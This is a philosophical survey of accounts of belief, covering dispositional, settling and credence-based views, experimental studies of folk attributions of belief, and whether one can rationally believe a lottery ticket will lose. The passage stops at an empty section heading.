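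One could reply that someone can be disposed to act on a belief without acting on it every time. In most of her life, the ticket holder does act as if the ticket will lose. She goes to work, pays her rent from her salary and does not spend the prize in advance. Perhaps that is enough for a tendency to act on the belief, even if something else outweighs it when the offer comes. But what outweighs it is the small uncertainty that remains in the belief itself, not a competing desire or a further belief about the lottery, and Stalnaker's formula, as it stands, does not account for that uncertainty.

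Ramsey's method can accommodate the ticket holder. If readiness to act comes in degrees, the holder is acting exactly as someone with a credence of 0.999999 that the ticket will lose should. The same goes for a case of Price's, in which he lends a valuable book to a friend, tells himself he is quite sure the friend will return it, and writes his name on the flyleaf anyway. Suppose the book is worth $50, the friend has a one in a hundred chance of forgetting to return it, and a name would bring back half of all forgotten books. Writing the name is then worth 25 cents, a good return for a few seconds' work. Price uses the example to suggest that we may not really believe what we say we are sure of, but it seems at least as natural to say that he believes it and takes an easy precaution.

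Ramsey's method measures only credence, so it explains why the holder keeps her ticket but doesn't determine whether she believes outright that it will lose. One could add that outright belief is a readiness to act above some level, but this would be another threshold view, and the lottery and the preface would create the same problems for it.

In *On Believing and Being Convinced*, Silva tries to separate degrees of readiness from credence. He holds that a person's degree of conviction in a proposition is roughly the strength of her disposition to rely on it, and that she can be extremely confident of it without being convinced of it or even thinking it is true. He also argues that a person can suspend a belief without losing it, because a disposition can persist while something prevents it from showing. So a traveller who checks her terminal might still believe what she remembers, even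 though she has stopped relying on it. This is less plausible for the ticket holder if she would refuse every such offer on any day of her life, because her refusal does not look like a temporary obstacle to a disposition to sell.

### Believers who cannot act

The ticket holder can act on her belief in some situations, but in *Mental Reality* (1994) Galen Strawson imagines creatures who can't act at all. His weather watchers live rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts and desires, and they may believe that rain is coming and hope that it holds off. Unlike paralysed people, they have never had limbs or any other means of behaving. Strawson says that they do not even have dispositions to behave. If such creatures are possible, readiness to act is not necessary for belief.

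One reply, that a weather watcher would take shelter if it had legs, seems too easy. With legs it would be a different kind of creature, and even a stone might act if we gave it a brain and a body. A better reply is that the relevant actions can be mental. A weather watcher who sees dark clouds can conclude that rain is coming, and then that the ground will soon be wet. Its belief serves as a premise even though it never leads to movement. With this reply we can keep Ramsey's idea that we draw conclusions from our beliefs, but we have to give up the claim that belief must be a readiness for outward behaviour.

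Price's objection uses an ordinary belief, so it still applies if someone denies that the weather watchers are possible or refuses to draw conclusions from such a strange case. He believes on the authority of geologists that land once joined England to the Continent where the Straits of Dover now are. He has never acted on this belief and probably never will. A defender of the view can say that he would act on it in suitable circumstances, such as if he were looking for fossils on the seabed, and Bain thought that all such unused knowledge contained a hidden reference to action. Price accepts that people can have dispositions they never use. But he is quite sure that he holds this belief, and if believing were only a readiness to act, he would have almost no evidence that he does, because he has never acted on it.

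### Acting without believing

A different objection is that people are often ready to act on things they do not believe. J. David Velleman argues in *On the Aim of Belief* (2000) that imagination can move people to act in the same way that belief does. A child pretending to be an elephant swings his arm like a trunk and dips it into an imaginary pail of water. If he is absorbed in the game, he imagines that he is an elephant and does what would make sense if he were one, so he is disposed to act as if he were an elephant without believing that he is. Velleman thinks that a child who acted only because he wanted to behave like an elephant and believed that elephants drink this way would be doing an impression, not absorbed in a game.

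Velleman concludes that belief differs from imagination instead in aiming at the truth. A person's beliefs normally change in response to evidence, while the child can go on imagining that he is an elephant even when the mirror plainly shows a boy. According to Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025), most philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that evidence typically produces beliefs, and that beliefs typically lead people to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the beliefs were true. But delusions and some religious beliefs seem to resist evidence, so separating belief from imagination by its response to evidence also has difficulties. Ganapini proposes the weaker requirement that beliefs, even very irrational ones, be minimally rational.

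Neil Van Leeuwen has defended the role of action by pointing out that pretending depends on belief. The child acts like an elephant only because he believes that he is playing, and if the house caught fire he would run out on two legs. What he imagines guides him only within the game, but his beliefs guide him outside it too. This seems to be a real difference. But if belief is readiness to act in every setting, the ticket holder again doesn't count as believing that her ticket will lose, since she acts as if it will when she plans her budget but not when someone offers her a cent for it.

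Stalnaker's formula for desire faces a similar problem. *On Desire 2018* describes an objection, discussed by Graham Oddie, in which a demon plants a chip in a man's brain. The chip makes him turn on any radio within reach whenever he believes he can. He has the disposition that the formula describes, but it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on if he sees nothing good about their being on. Since Stalnaker explains belief partly through desire, a fault in his formula for desire also affects his formula for belief.

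### Feeling and thinking

Eric Schwitzgebel keeps the idea that believing is a matter of dispositions, but he includes dispositions to feel and think as well as to act. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), he says that each belief has a stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people tend to associate with it, and that to believe something is to fit its stereotype well enough. A man who believes that there is beer in the fridge will probably go there if he wants one, and say yes if a guest asks. He will also feel surprised if he finds the fridge empty, and be ready to conclude that there is beer in the house. Personality traits work in much the same way, since no single act or feeling makes a person generous, and nobody could list everything a generous person is disposed to do.

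Experimental evidence supports including more than deliberate action. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe research in which smokers received cigarettes with or without nicotine, and half of each group heard the truth about which kind they had. Believing that they were getting nicotine affected the smokers' cravings more than actually getting it.

This account deals well with many of the earlier cases. Price can feel surprised when someone denies that there was a land bridge to the Continent, and a weather watcher can be surprised by sunshine. The pretending child would be astonished to find a real trunk on his face. The ticket holder is harder to classify. She does not expect to win, makes no plans for the money and would be amazed if her number came up. All of this fits the stereotype for believing that she will lose, and only her refusal to sell does not fit. Schwitzgebel allows for in-between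 cases, where it is neither quite right nor quite wrong to say that someone believes something, and hers may be one of them. However, most of the dispositions that seem to show outright belief here would fit a high credence just as well. A woman who thought only that she would very probably lose would also make no plans and be amazed to win.

### Words against deeds

If belief were mainly a readiness to act, we might expect people to judge what others believe by what they do. Rose, Buckwalter and Turri (2014), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions*, tested this with stories about Capgras syndrome, a disorder in which patients insist that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. Many patients go on living with the supposed impostor as before, so some philosophers have argued that they do not really believe what they say.

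In the first experiment, 121 Americans read about Don, who suffers a brain injury and then tells people that his wife Katherine has been replaced by an impostor. In one version he still eats, goes out and sleeps with her, while in another he refuses to do any of these. The researchers asked some participants whether Don "believes" that she is an impostor and others whether he "thinks" so on some level. Between 90% and 100% said yes in every condition, and Don's behaviour made no significant difference.

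The second experiment, with 202 people, varied how often Don spoke. In every version he went on living with Katherine as usual, but he called her an impostor either once or every day. Each participant rated a single statement on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The average ratings were:

| Statement | Don says it once | Don says it daily |
|---|---|---|
| He believes she is an impostor | −0.76 | 1.54 |
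| He believes she is his wife | 0.88 | −0.35 |
| He thinks she is an impostor | 0.19 | 1.50 |
| He thinks she is his wife | 1.40 | 0.68 |

When Don said only once that Katherine was an impostor, people tended to deny that he believed it. When he said it every day, they agreed that he believed it, even though he had shared his home and bed with her throughout. They also agreed that he thought she was his wife, so they credited him with two conflicting thoughts. In another experiment, 63% preferred to say that Don "actually believes" Katherine is an impostor rather than that he "just imagines" it.

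A larger study, Rose, Machery and colleagues' *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, repeated the first experiment with 5,788 people in 22 countries. Among those who understood the story, 91% said that Don believed Katherine was an impostor when his actions matched his words, and 80% said so when they did not. The researchers suggest that people everywhere follow a rule of first considering what someone sincerely says and turning to other behaviour only if that leaves the matter unclear. The results do not quite support so strict a rule, because the mismatch lowered the figure by 11 percentage points overall and by 34 points among participants in Guangzhou. Some people were evidently considering Don's actions as well as his words.

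These studies show how people use the word "belief", which may not settle what beliefs are. They count against the claim that our everyday concept of belief requires matching actions. They also suggest that most people would accept that a ticket holder believes her ticket will lose if she regularly said so, even while she kept it. But many ticket holders are reluctant to say flatly that their ticket will lose, and none of the experiments tested someone whose refusal to act was a sensible response to the odds.

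### How well beliefs predict behaviour

Psychologists have also measured how closely beliefs and actions go together. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín (2025), in *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence*, report an average correlation of 0.17 across all kinds of behaviour, with 0.11 for health and 0.07 for the environment. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 no relation. At 0.17, differences in belief account for about 3% of the differences in behaviour.

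They treat a belief as a judgment of probability and reject the definition of belief as a disposition to act, because that definition presupposes the connection they want to measure. This is a reasonable choice for their purposes, but it does not refute the definition. All glasses are fragile, but how many break depends on how many are dropped. Weak correlations don't contradict Stalnaker either, because his formula does not link single beliefs to single acts. Two parents may both believe that vaccines are safe, while only one can get to a clinic. The figures are more damaging to the common assumption that we can predict what people will do from one thing they believe.

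Granados Samayoa and Albarracín propose that a belief affects behaviour when a person draws an inference from it to something she might do. She is more likely to draw one when she already has a goal of acting. In a reply, *Beliefs, Behaviors, and the Inferences That Bind Them* (2025), Macnamara and Burgoyne asked for a clearer distinction between behaviour, such as studying, and performance, such as test results. In another reply, Imhoff and Oeberst suggested that correlations between beliefs and behaviour might be low because researchers often observe a behaviour only once. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín answer in *Beliefs and Belief-to-Behavior Inferences* (2025) that habits predict behaviour much better than beliefs do, with an average correlation of 0.45, so the way researchers measure behaviour cannot be the whole explanation.

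Another critic, Pierre, objected that the proposal is almost a tautology, since it seems to say only that beliefs lead to action when people are thinking about how to act. In response, the two psychologists report an experiment in which 102 people read four articles about fictitious products, some favourable and some unfavourable. After two articles, the participants listed what they would need to know to check the information. After the other two, they listed how it might affect their behaviour. The articles influenced their attitudes and intentions more when they had listed effects on their behaviour. The experiment did not measure whether anyone went on to act.

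People probably leave many beliefs unused because they don't work out what follows from them, as may have happened to the man in the cellar. The ticket holder doesn't have that excuse, because she can see at once what follows from her belief.

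## Belief as treating a question as settled

Price said that a person who believes something adds it to her stock of premises. Many philosophers now hold a similar view, the settling view, on which to believe *p* is to be disposed to treat the question whether *p* as closed, in both reasoning and action. A woman who believes there is beer in the fridge offers her guest one, but if she merely thinks it likely, she may look first. Fogal, in *Reasons and Belief*, describes this as a common way of distinguishing belief from high confidence. Belief disposes a person to treat a question as settled and to resist reopening it, while someone with high confidence can keep inquiring.

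The settling view seems to make the ticket holder harder to understand. If she regards it as settled that her ticket will lose, it is not obvious why she should keep it. But the main argument for the view starts from the limits of human reasoning and does not involve lotteries.

### Renzo's choice of train

Ross and Schroeder imagine that Renzo has rented a DVD from a shop on Canal Street and must return it within twenty minutes to avoid a $5 fine. The Canal Street Express costs $3 and will get him there in time. The Broadway train costs $2, but it is as likely as not to pass Canal Street without stopping, and then he will be late. He compares what each train might cost him:

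| | Broadway train stops (0.5) | Broadway train doesn't stop (0.5) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the Broadway train | $2 | $7 | $4.50 |
| Take the express | $3 | $3 | $3.00 |

Renzo takes the express. His table leaves out many possibilities, such as that the fare has gone up, that the Broadway train will be too late even if it stops, or that a mugger will take all his money. He isn't certain that he will spend exactly $2 if he takes the Broadway train and it stops, but he treats this as true.

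Now suppose that he takes one more possibility into account. There is a chance of one in 10,000 that the ticket scanner will reject his ticket, whichever train he takes, and he will have to buy another. His table now needs four columns of outcomes:

| | Ticket accepted, train stops (0.49995) | Ticket accepted, train doesn't stop (0.49995) | Ticket rejected, train stops (0.00005) | Ticket rejected, train doesn't stop (0.00005) | Expected cost |
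|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the Broadway train | $2 | $7 | $4 | $9 | $4.5002 |
| Take the express | $3 | $3 | $6 | $6 | $3.0003 |

He has done twice the work to learn that the express saves him $1.4999 instead of $1.50. Each further yes-or-no possibility doubles the number of columns, so ten require 1,024 columns and twenty require more than a million. The shop would close long before he filled in that many. Leonard Savage, who gave decision theory one of its standard forms, accepted that anyone who uses the theory has to treat some uncertain consequences as if they were certain.

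With either table, Renzo acts as if the scanner will accept his ticket, since the express is the better choice if it does. But he treats this as true only when he uses the smaller table. Ross and Schroeder think belief depends on which table a person uses, not just on which train he takes.

### An automatic disposition that can give way

Leaving possibilities out would not help Renzo much if he first had to decide, for each one, whether to leave it out. That decision would also take reasoning, and he would again have to leave some possibilities out. If he always had to decide first, he could never begin. If at some stage he considered every possibility, he would face the unmanageable table. Ross and Schroeder conclude that people must have automatic dispositions to treat some uncertain propositions as true.

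However, a disposition that nothing could override would lead people to take terrible risks for trivial gains. The disposition therefore has to be defeasible, meaning that it can give way when the harm from a mistake is obvious. Ross and Schroeder propose that having such a disposition is at least part of believing something. On their reasoning disposition account, a person who believes *p* is automatically but defeasibly disposed to treat *p* as true in her reasoning.

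The account also explains why a false belief, unlike a high credence in a falsehood, is always a mistake. If Renzo treats it as true that the fare is $2 when it has gone up to $4, he is reasoning about a situation he isn't in.

Laura Soter's comparison between beliefs and emotions, which Fogal discusses, suggests how a disposition can give way while the belief remains. A growling dog automatically frightens a walker, and fear normally makes people run, but she can make herself stand still even though she remains frightened. Evidence produces beliefs just as automatically, and Soter argues that a person can deliberately keep a belief from having its usual effects on what she thinks and does.

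### Why no level of confidence will do

Ross and Schroeder argue that their account is incompatible with every threshold view, even one on which the threshold rises when more is at stake. They imagine a character, Quirin, who is disposed to treat something as true when his credence in it is between 0.99 and 0.999999. When his credence is higher but still below 1, he is disposed to treat it only as extremely probable.

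Suppose Quirin believes that his train leaves at nine, with a credence of 0.995. On a threshold view, the threshold in his situation can then be no higher than 0.995, so he would also believe it if his credence were 0.9999999. But with that credence he would not be disposed to treat it as true. A threshold view therefore allows belief without the disposition that, according to Ross and Schroeder, every belief involves.

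They extend the argument to any definition of belief as a combination of credences and preferences. If the combination allows a credence below 1, someone could have it and still be disposed to treat *p* as merely very probable. If it requires a credence of 1, they say, the person's disposition to treat *p* as true could never give way, whereas the disposition that comes with belief can.

A defender of the threshold view might answer that something has gone wrong with Quirin. A heart's job is to pump blood, but a heart that has stopped pumping is still a heart. Similarly, high credence might normally dispose people to treat a proposition as true, and might still count as belief in the rare person who lacks that disposition. Ross and Schroeder need the stronger claim that nobody can believe a proposition without the disposition. Quirin's case doesn't clearly support this, since it sounds odd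 to say that he stops believing his train leaves at nine when he becomes surer of it. But the case does show that two people can be equally confident and reason differently.

### Two baseball fans

Weatherson used to define belief by a person's credences and preferences, as described earlier. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge: A Human Interest Story*, gives up that definition, partly because of Ross and Schroeder's criticisms, and makes belief depend on what a person takes as given when she reasons. His example involves two fans of the Boston Red Sox, Sully and Mack, who remember their team winning baseball's World Series in 2004. Someone offers each of them a free choice between two bets:

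- Bet A pays $50 if the Red Sox win this year.
- Bet B pays $60 if the team that won in 2004 wins this year.

Sully sees that if the Red Sox win, B pays more, and if they don't, neither bet pays anything. He chooses B without thinking about probabilities. Game theorists call this weak dominance reasoning, which means choosing an option because it might turn out better than the alternative and cannot turn out worse. Mack wonders whether the famous win was in 2004 or 2005. He decides it was very probably 2004, so B is very probably the better bet, and he chooses it too.

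Weatherson stresses that these are different psychological processes and neither is a simplified version of the other. If Sully drew a table like Renzo's, every column would be a case in which the Red Sox won in 2004, while Mack would also need a column in which they did not.

On Weatherson's account, a belief that *p* has to meet two conditions. First, there must be some possible decision in which the person would take *p* as given, even if that decision is unlikely to arise. Sully, for example, will probably never meet a stranger offering free bets. Second, the person must answer any question that currently interests her in the same way whether or not someone adds "if *p*" to it. If Erwin believes that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415, he will say that six full centuries have passed since then. He will give the same answer, for the same reasons, if someone asks how many have passed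 supposing that it took place in 1415. Mack does not meet the second condition while he is choosing. He would pick B with or without the supposition that the Red Sox won in 2004, but without it he has to consider that they might not have won.

Ross and Schroeder think a person can keep a belief on an occasion when she doesn't rely on it, whereas Weatherson thinks a sensible person loses her belief that *p* for as long as she is unwilling to take *p* as given. He develops Ramsey's comparison of beliefs to maps with an example from his childhood in Melbourne, where almost every driver owned the same street directory. It worked well for driving but was useless for hiking, so sensible people used another map in the hills. A stubborn man might still take the directory on a hike and steer by it, though this would be irrational. Similarly, a stubborn person can keep a belief in a situation where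 he ought to set it aside.

Weatherson adds that he means the state of mind involved in knowing something, which may not be what people ordinarily call believing or thinking.

### Believing and wondering

Friedman (2019), in *Inquiry and Belief*, explains settledness through inquiry instead of decisions. In her example, someone has shot a doctor in Oxford, and the fictional detective Inspector Morse investigates. Normally he wonders who did it and tries to find out. In a second version, Morse shot her himself. In a third, an old enemy shot her and planted false memories that convince Morse he did it. In both of these versions, Morse may question witnesses and take notes to avoid suspicion, but he isn't really inquiring. In the third, his belief is false, so he doesn't know who shot the doctor. It therefore seems that belief without knowledge is enough to end an inquiry.

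Friedman concludes that one ought not to believe a complete answer to a question and inquire into that question at the same time. To inquire, in her sense, a person must have an attitude such as curiosity or wonder, which aims at an answer; gathering information is not enough. A person can break the rule, for example by wondering where her keys are when she has momentarily forgotten that she knows. But her attitudes then conflict, much as they would if she believed two contradictory things. According to Friedman, this helps explain why it sounds so bad to say "Morse killed the doctor, but I wonder who killed the doctor."

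Under this rule, a believer can still have some doubts, and she can collect more evidence to convince a stubborn friend. She can also double-check her answer, as long as she gives up the belief before she reopens the question. Critics object to this requirement because many people seem to keep their beliefs while they check.

Richard Holton holds that belief is stable because believers resist reconsidering what they believe. Friedman doesn't claim this, and on her view a question can be settled for someone at noon and open again a minute later, as long as it isn't both at once.

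High credence does not conflict with inquiry in this way. Suppose someone tosses four fair coins out of sight. The chance that they all land heads is 1/16, so one's credence that they didn't should be 0.9375, yet it is still reasonable to wonder whether they did. With twenty coins, the credence rises to about 0.999999, the same as the ticket holder's, and wondering still seems reasonable. Friedman extends the argument to infinitely many tosses, where the probability of all heads is zero. If she is right, no credence settles a question merely by being high enough. She doesn't deny that a high credence based on other evidence may often accompany a settled question.

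### Certainty for practical purposes

Wedgwood's *Outright Belief* begins with a problem for the view that believing something is treating it as true. A person who takes something for granted seems to treat it as certain. Yet most people who believe that Dushanbe is the capital of Tajikistan are less sure of this than that one and one make two. They seem to treat the same proposition as both certain and uncertain, and what they should conclude from it depends on which they do. Suppose a woman believes *p* with a credence of 0.9, and *q* has a probability of 0.99 if *p* is true and cannot be true otherwise. She should be 99% confident of *q* if she uses *p* as a premise, but only 89.1% confident (0.9 × 0.99) if she uses her credence in *p*.

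Wedgwood's solution is that people have two kinds of credence. Theoretical credences reflect how well the evidence supports a proposition, and practical credences guide decisions. When he chooses between the bus and the train from London to Oxford, he considers light and heavy traffic but ignores the possibility that the bus will crash, although he has evidence that buses sometimes do. Outright belief in *p* is then a stable disposition to have a practical credence of 1 in *p* for normal practical purposes.

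The disposition doesn't have to cover abnormal purposes. Wedgwood imagines a bet that pays him a dollar if Dublin is the capital of Ireland and has him tortured to death if it isn't. He would refuse, but he thinks he could still naturally say that he definitely believes Dublin is the capital. His theoretical credence is slightly below 1, so he can recognise the danger and switch to a more cautious practical credence.

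People cannot simply adopt whatever practical credence would be most useful. A lawyer may assume for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent while being almost sure that he is guilty. Philosophers call this acceptance and distinguish it from belief. Wedgwood requires practical credences to be as close to the truth as possible, given the theoretical ones, but lets the situation determine how severely to penalise large errors. In the simplest case, a practical credence *x* has an expected penalty of

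*c*(1 − *x*)^*n* + (1 − *c*)*x*^*n*

where *c* is the theoretical credence and *n* depends on the situation. If *c* is 0.9, the best practical credence is 0.75 when *n* is 3, exactly 0.9 when *n* is 2, and about 0.9999999997 when *n* is 1.1.

Wedgwood thinks that most ordinary situations are like the last one. But for any *n* above 1, the best practical credence is below 1 whenever the theoretical credence is, so the penalties he proposes never produce the practical certainty that he identifies with belief. Even a tiny gap matters for this account, because someone with a credence of 0.9999999997 still has to include the remaining possibility in her calculations. If *n* were exactly 1, the best practical credence would be 1 for anything more likely than not, which seems far too low a threshold for belief.

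Roger Clarke and Daniel Greco have a simpler proposal. As Staffel explains in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, they hold that believing something means having a credence of 1 in it, but that a person's credence in the same proposition can be 1 in one context and lower in another. Dylan Dodd has also argued that belief requires a credence of 1.

This avoids the lottery paradox within a single context. If two propositions each have a probability of 1, so does their conjunction, so conjunction closure holds. A woman who is certain that one of 1,000 tickets will win cannot also be certain that each ticket will lose, so she must treat at least one as a possible winner. An obvious objection is that someone with a credence of 1 in a proposition should bet on it at any odds, yet people who believe that Dublin is the capital of Ireland don't bet their lives on it. Defenders can answer that such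 a bet changes the context, because it makes a person consider that she might be wrong.

### Whether beliefs save effort

Apart from Friedman's, these accounts owe much of their appeal to the idea that beliefs make reasoning easier. Staffel illustrates the idea with a person who wonders how likely it is to rain during a tennis match but doesn't remember where the match is:

| City | Credence that the match is there | Chance of rain there |
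|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.48 | 0.7 |
| Boston | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| Los Angeles | 0.04 | 0.1 |

If she considers all three cities, the probability of rain is (0.48 × 0.7) + (0.48 × 0.9) + (0.04 × 0.1) = 0.772. If she believes the match is in New York or Boston, she can ignore Los Angeles and average 0.7 and 0.9 to get 0.8. This answer is slightly wrong but much easier to calculate.

To use the average, however, she has to raise her credences in New York and Boston from 0.48 to 0.5 so that they add up to 1. Staffel calls this adjustment pseudo-conditionalization. Conditionalization is the standard rule for changing credences after learning something for certain, but the woman has learned nothing and is only ignoring a possibility. The calculation is easy with three cities, but treating one thing as true can affect the probabilities of many others. Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that such calculations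 are in general NP-hard, which roughly means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every large problem. Psychologists have also found that people follow the rule only approximately. If having beliefs required pseudo-conditionalization, managing them might take more effort than they save.

Staffel keeps the idea that beliefs simplify reasoning but denies that people pseudo-conditionalize or that they ought to. She compares requiring it to giving students bicycles to cross a large campus faster and then forbidding them to ride above walking speed. She questions Leitgeb's theory on the same grounds, because he says that beliefs simplify reasoning but sets standards for them that he admits people cannot fully meet.

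A person might instead leave her other credences alone. In the tennis example, New York and Boston would stay at 0.48 each, which adds up to 0.96. This is slightly incoherent, but Staffel thinks that slight incoherence does little harm. The shortcut isn't always less accurate. With these credences, the calculated probability of rain is 0.768, which is closer to the correct 0.772 than the coherent answer of 0.8. This is luck, because the coherent answer would be exactly right if the chance of rain in Los Angeles were 0.8.

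Kinney (2025), in *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, agrees that pseudo-conditionalization as Staffel models it is just as hard to compute as full Bayesian updating. But he offers a different model that is manageable, so he thinks beliefs can still simplify reasoning in this way. His model relies on beliefs about which propositions affect the probability of which others. For example, someone who believes that the chance of rain depends on the city and not on who is playing can ignore the players, which would save a great deal of work. But that belief is about how propositions are related, and it does not follow that believing a single proposition, such as that a ticket will lose, also saves effort.

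Even if ignoring possibilities saves effort, people may not need beliefs to do it. Palmira (2023), in *Reasoning Simplifying Attitudes*, cites an argument by Alexander Dinges that credences can also simplify reasoning. For instance, rounding a credence of 0.4837 to 0.5 makes the arithmetic easier without settling any question. Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, suggests that people could use acceptance instead, since a person who gives something a probability of 1 to make her reasoning easier does so for a practical reason, like the lawyer. Staffel answers that acceptance is voluntary, while people ignore most possibilities automatically. Jackson replies that people seem able to control which possibilities they consider.

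Ross and Schroeder's point about Renzo favours Staffel here, because nobody could start reasoning if they had to decide deliberately on every omission. But an automatic omission is not always a belief. Renzo may ignore the ticket scanner because it has never occurred to him that it might reject his ticket, and this seems different from believing that the scanner will accept the ticket. So limited minds must leave things out, but this alone does not show that they do so by having beliefs.

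Jackson also notes that if beliefs only simplified reasoning, a mind without limits might have no use for them. She thinks they may have other roles, such as letting people take a stand on moral, political or religious questions.

### What happens when the offer comes

Believing that her ticket will lose would save the holder effort in most of what she does, but the accounts differ on what happens to this belief when she refuses the one-cent offer.

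Ross and Schroeder can say that the ticket holder keeps her belief. They imagine that Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but would not bet her life on it to win a penny. It is implausible that she stops believing it when someone proposes the bet. The ticket holder can likewise keep her belief even though the thought of losing $500,000 stops her from relying on it. Giving up a useful belief for every unusual offer and forming it again afterwards would also waste effort.

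Ross and Schroeder, however, distinguish having a belief from actively believing it at a particular moment. They think a person is justified in actively believing *p* only if it is rational for her to treat *p* as true in her current situation. So on their view, the ticket holder may have the belief throughout, but she isn't justified in actively believing that her ticket will lose while she considers the offer. Yet it seems sensible for her to say, "I'm sure it will lose, but I'm not selling it for a cent."

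On Wedgwood's account, the answer depends on which purposes are normal. The bet on Dublin is so bizarre that refusing it doesn't count against the belief. The ticket holder treats her ticket as a loser when she plans her budget, and if that is the normal purpose, she believes it will lose. But a lottery ticket has little practical use except as a chance to win. She takes that chance into account when she buys the ticket, keeps it and checks the result. If these are the normal purposes, she never believed it would lose.

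Weatherson's second condition, like his earlier definition, implies that while the holder considers the offer, she doesn't believe that her ticket will lose, because supposing that it will lose would change her answer. He draws the same conclusion about Erwin, who refuses to stake everyone's welfare on the Battle of Agincourt having taken place in 1415 and so doesn't believe, at that moment, that it did. A more stubborn holder might keep taking it as given that her ticket will lose and sell it for a cent. She would still believe that it will lose, but her belief would be irrational.

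Clarke and Greco's view leads to a similar result. If the holder's credence that she will lose were 1, the ticket would be worthless to her and she ought to take the cent. Since she rationally refuses, her credence must be below 1, and she no longer believes that she will lose. The belief could also disappear when she has nothing to decide, for example if a friend told her about someone who had won and this made her consider the possibility of winning.

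Friedman's rule does not directly bear on the refusal, because the offer makes the holder ask whether to sell, not whether her ticket will lose. But Friedman thinks the second question is usually open long before any offer, since otherwise it is hard to see why the holder bought the ticket or kept it. If she is curious about the result, she ought not to believe that she will lose. Someone who found the ticket in a birthday card and had no interest in the draw could believe it would lose without breaking the rule, and could still turn down the one-cent offer because of the odds.

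## Whether it is rational to believe that a ticket will lose

The ticket example is a test of how rational belief relates to action only if the holder can rationally believe that her ticket will lose. If she should believe only that it will very probably lose, her refusal to sell it does not conflict with the principle that people should be ready to act on what they rationally believe.

One reason to say that she should not believe the ticket will lose is to keep conjunction closure. Smith, in *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, has some sympathy with this reason but notes that it cannot persuade anyone who is willing to give closure up. He and several other philosophers therefore look for a fault in the belief itself that does not depend on any paradox.

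### Evidence with no link to the result

Nelkin, in *The lottery paradox, knowledge and rationality*, traces the fault to the statistical nature of the holder's evidence. A person's evidence for a belief usually has a causal or explanatory connection with what makes the belief true. Shearer, in *An Unfortunate Outcome of Banning Statistical Support for Belief*, illustrates the point with someone who has just left a room and believes the furniture is still there because she has heard no strange noises. If someone were carrying out the sofa, she would probably hear it. The ticket holder's evidence has no such connection, because the odds are the same whether her ticket wins or loses. The odds don't explain why her ticket loses, since the winning ticket had the same odds, and the loss doesn't explain the odds.

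The difference also appears when the belief turns out to be false. If the sofa is gone, the woman will want to know how anyone moved it so quietly. If the ticket wins, its holder has nothing to investigate, because her evidence was accurate and she overlooked nothing.

Smith makes a related point, saying that evidence normically supports a proposition if the proposition is true in all the most normal situations in which a person has that evidence. When a wall looks red, its look normically supports the belief that it is red, because if it were really white, there would have to be some unusual circumstance, such as a hidden red lamp or a hallucination. But the odds in a lottery of 10,000 tickets do not normically support the belief that ticket 5472 has lost, even if that belief is as likely to be true as the belief about the wall, because drawing number 5472 from the barrel would not require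 any unusual circumstance.

This standard is so strict that it seems to commit Smith to saying that nobody is justified in believing that a fair coin will land tails at least once in 92 tosses. Ninety-two heads in a row is as normal as any other sequence of 92 tosses, and Smith has argued in another paper that it would not be surprising. But the chance of 92 heads is about one in five billion billion billion, and many people would find it odd to suspend judgment.

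### Knowledge, surprise and contrary evidence

Smith has three other arguments, each based on something he expects of any justified belief. He thinks a justified belief must be one that could be knowledge in favourable circumstances. A man who remembers leaving his keys on the kitchen table is justified in believing they are there. If a burglar has just taken them, his belief isn't knowledge, but it would have been without the burglar. The ticket holder's belief that her ticket will lose could never be knowledge if she has only the odds to go on. She can know only that the ticket will very probably lose, so that is what she may believe.

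This argument fails if, as Hill and Schechter think, she does know that she will lose. Others may say that odds are a kind of evidence that can justify belief without giving knowledge. Smith replies that we should hesitate to admit a new category of justified belief, since perception, memory and testimony can all provide both justification and knowledge.

He also argues that a person who is justified in believing something should be surprised to find it false. But nobody should be surprised when a stranger's ticket, number 6255, wins, because some ticket had to win and that one was as likely as any other. Improbable events are often unsurprising. If dice with 12, 10 and 6 sides land on 11, 7 and 4, the result had a 1 in 720 chance but is unremarkable. So nobody is justified in believing that ticket 6255 will lose, and the holder has no better evidence about her own ticket.

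The holder would be astonished to win. Smith thinks this doesn't show that she ought to be, but the holder has a reasonable answer. If someone had written down 11, 7 and 4 before throwing the dice, the result would have been remarkable, and buying a ticket is like writing down a number before the draw. Even so, her astonishment may reflect only high credence rather than belief. Silva describes a ticket holder, Sam, who is so confident of losing that he is "utterly unsurprised" when he does. But Silva says Sam never believed he would lose, because he was not inclined to assert it, throw the ticket away or use it as a premise.

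Smith also argues that a justified belief should be somewhat resilient to contrary evidence. Suppose the holder of ticket 5472 overhears a stranger say that it has won. She is immediately justified in believing this, just as she would be if the stranger had said that the lottery was ten years old. Smith infers that she had no justification for believing that she had lost, since the new evidence had nothing to overcome.

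The arithmetic suggests another explanation. Suppose that strangers name the wrong ticket 1% of the time, and that each of the other 9,999 tickets is equally likely to be the one they name by mistake. Then:

- The chance that 5472 has won and the stranger says so is 0.0001 × 0.99 = 0.000099.
- The chance that 5472 has lost and the stranger names it by mistake is 0.9999 × 0.01 ÷ 9,999 = 0.000001.

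After the remark, the probability that she has won is therefore 0.000099 ÷ 0.0001, or 99%. The odds had given her a reason to expect to lose, but she should now change her mind because a mistaken stranger would almost certainly have named a different ticket.

The odds do outweigh some contrary evidence. Fraudsters send emails announcing lottery wins to people who have won nothing. Suppose one loser in 1,000 receives such an email, and every winner receives a genuine one that looks the same. If a person with a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning gets one of these emails, the chance that she has won is still only about 9%, so she should go on believing that she has lost.

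### Blaming a suspect on the odds

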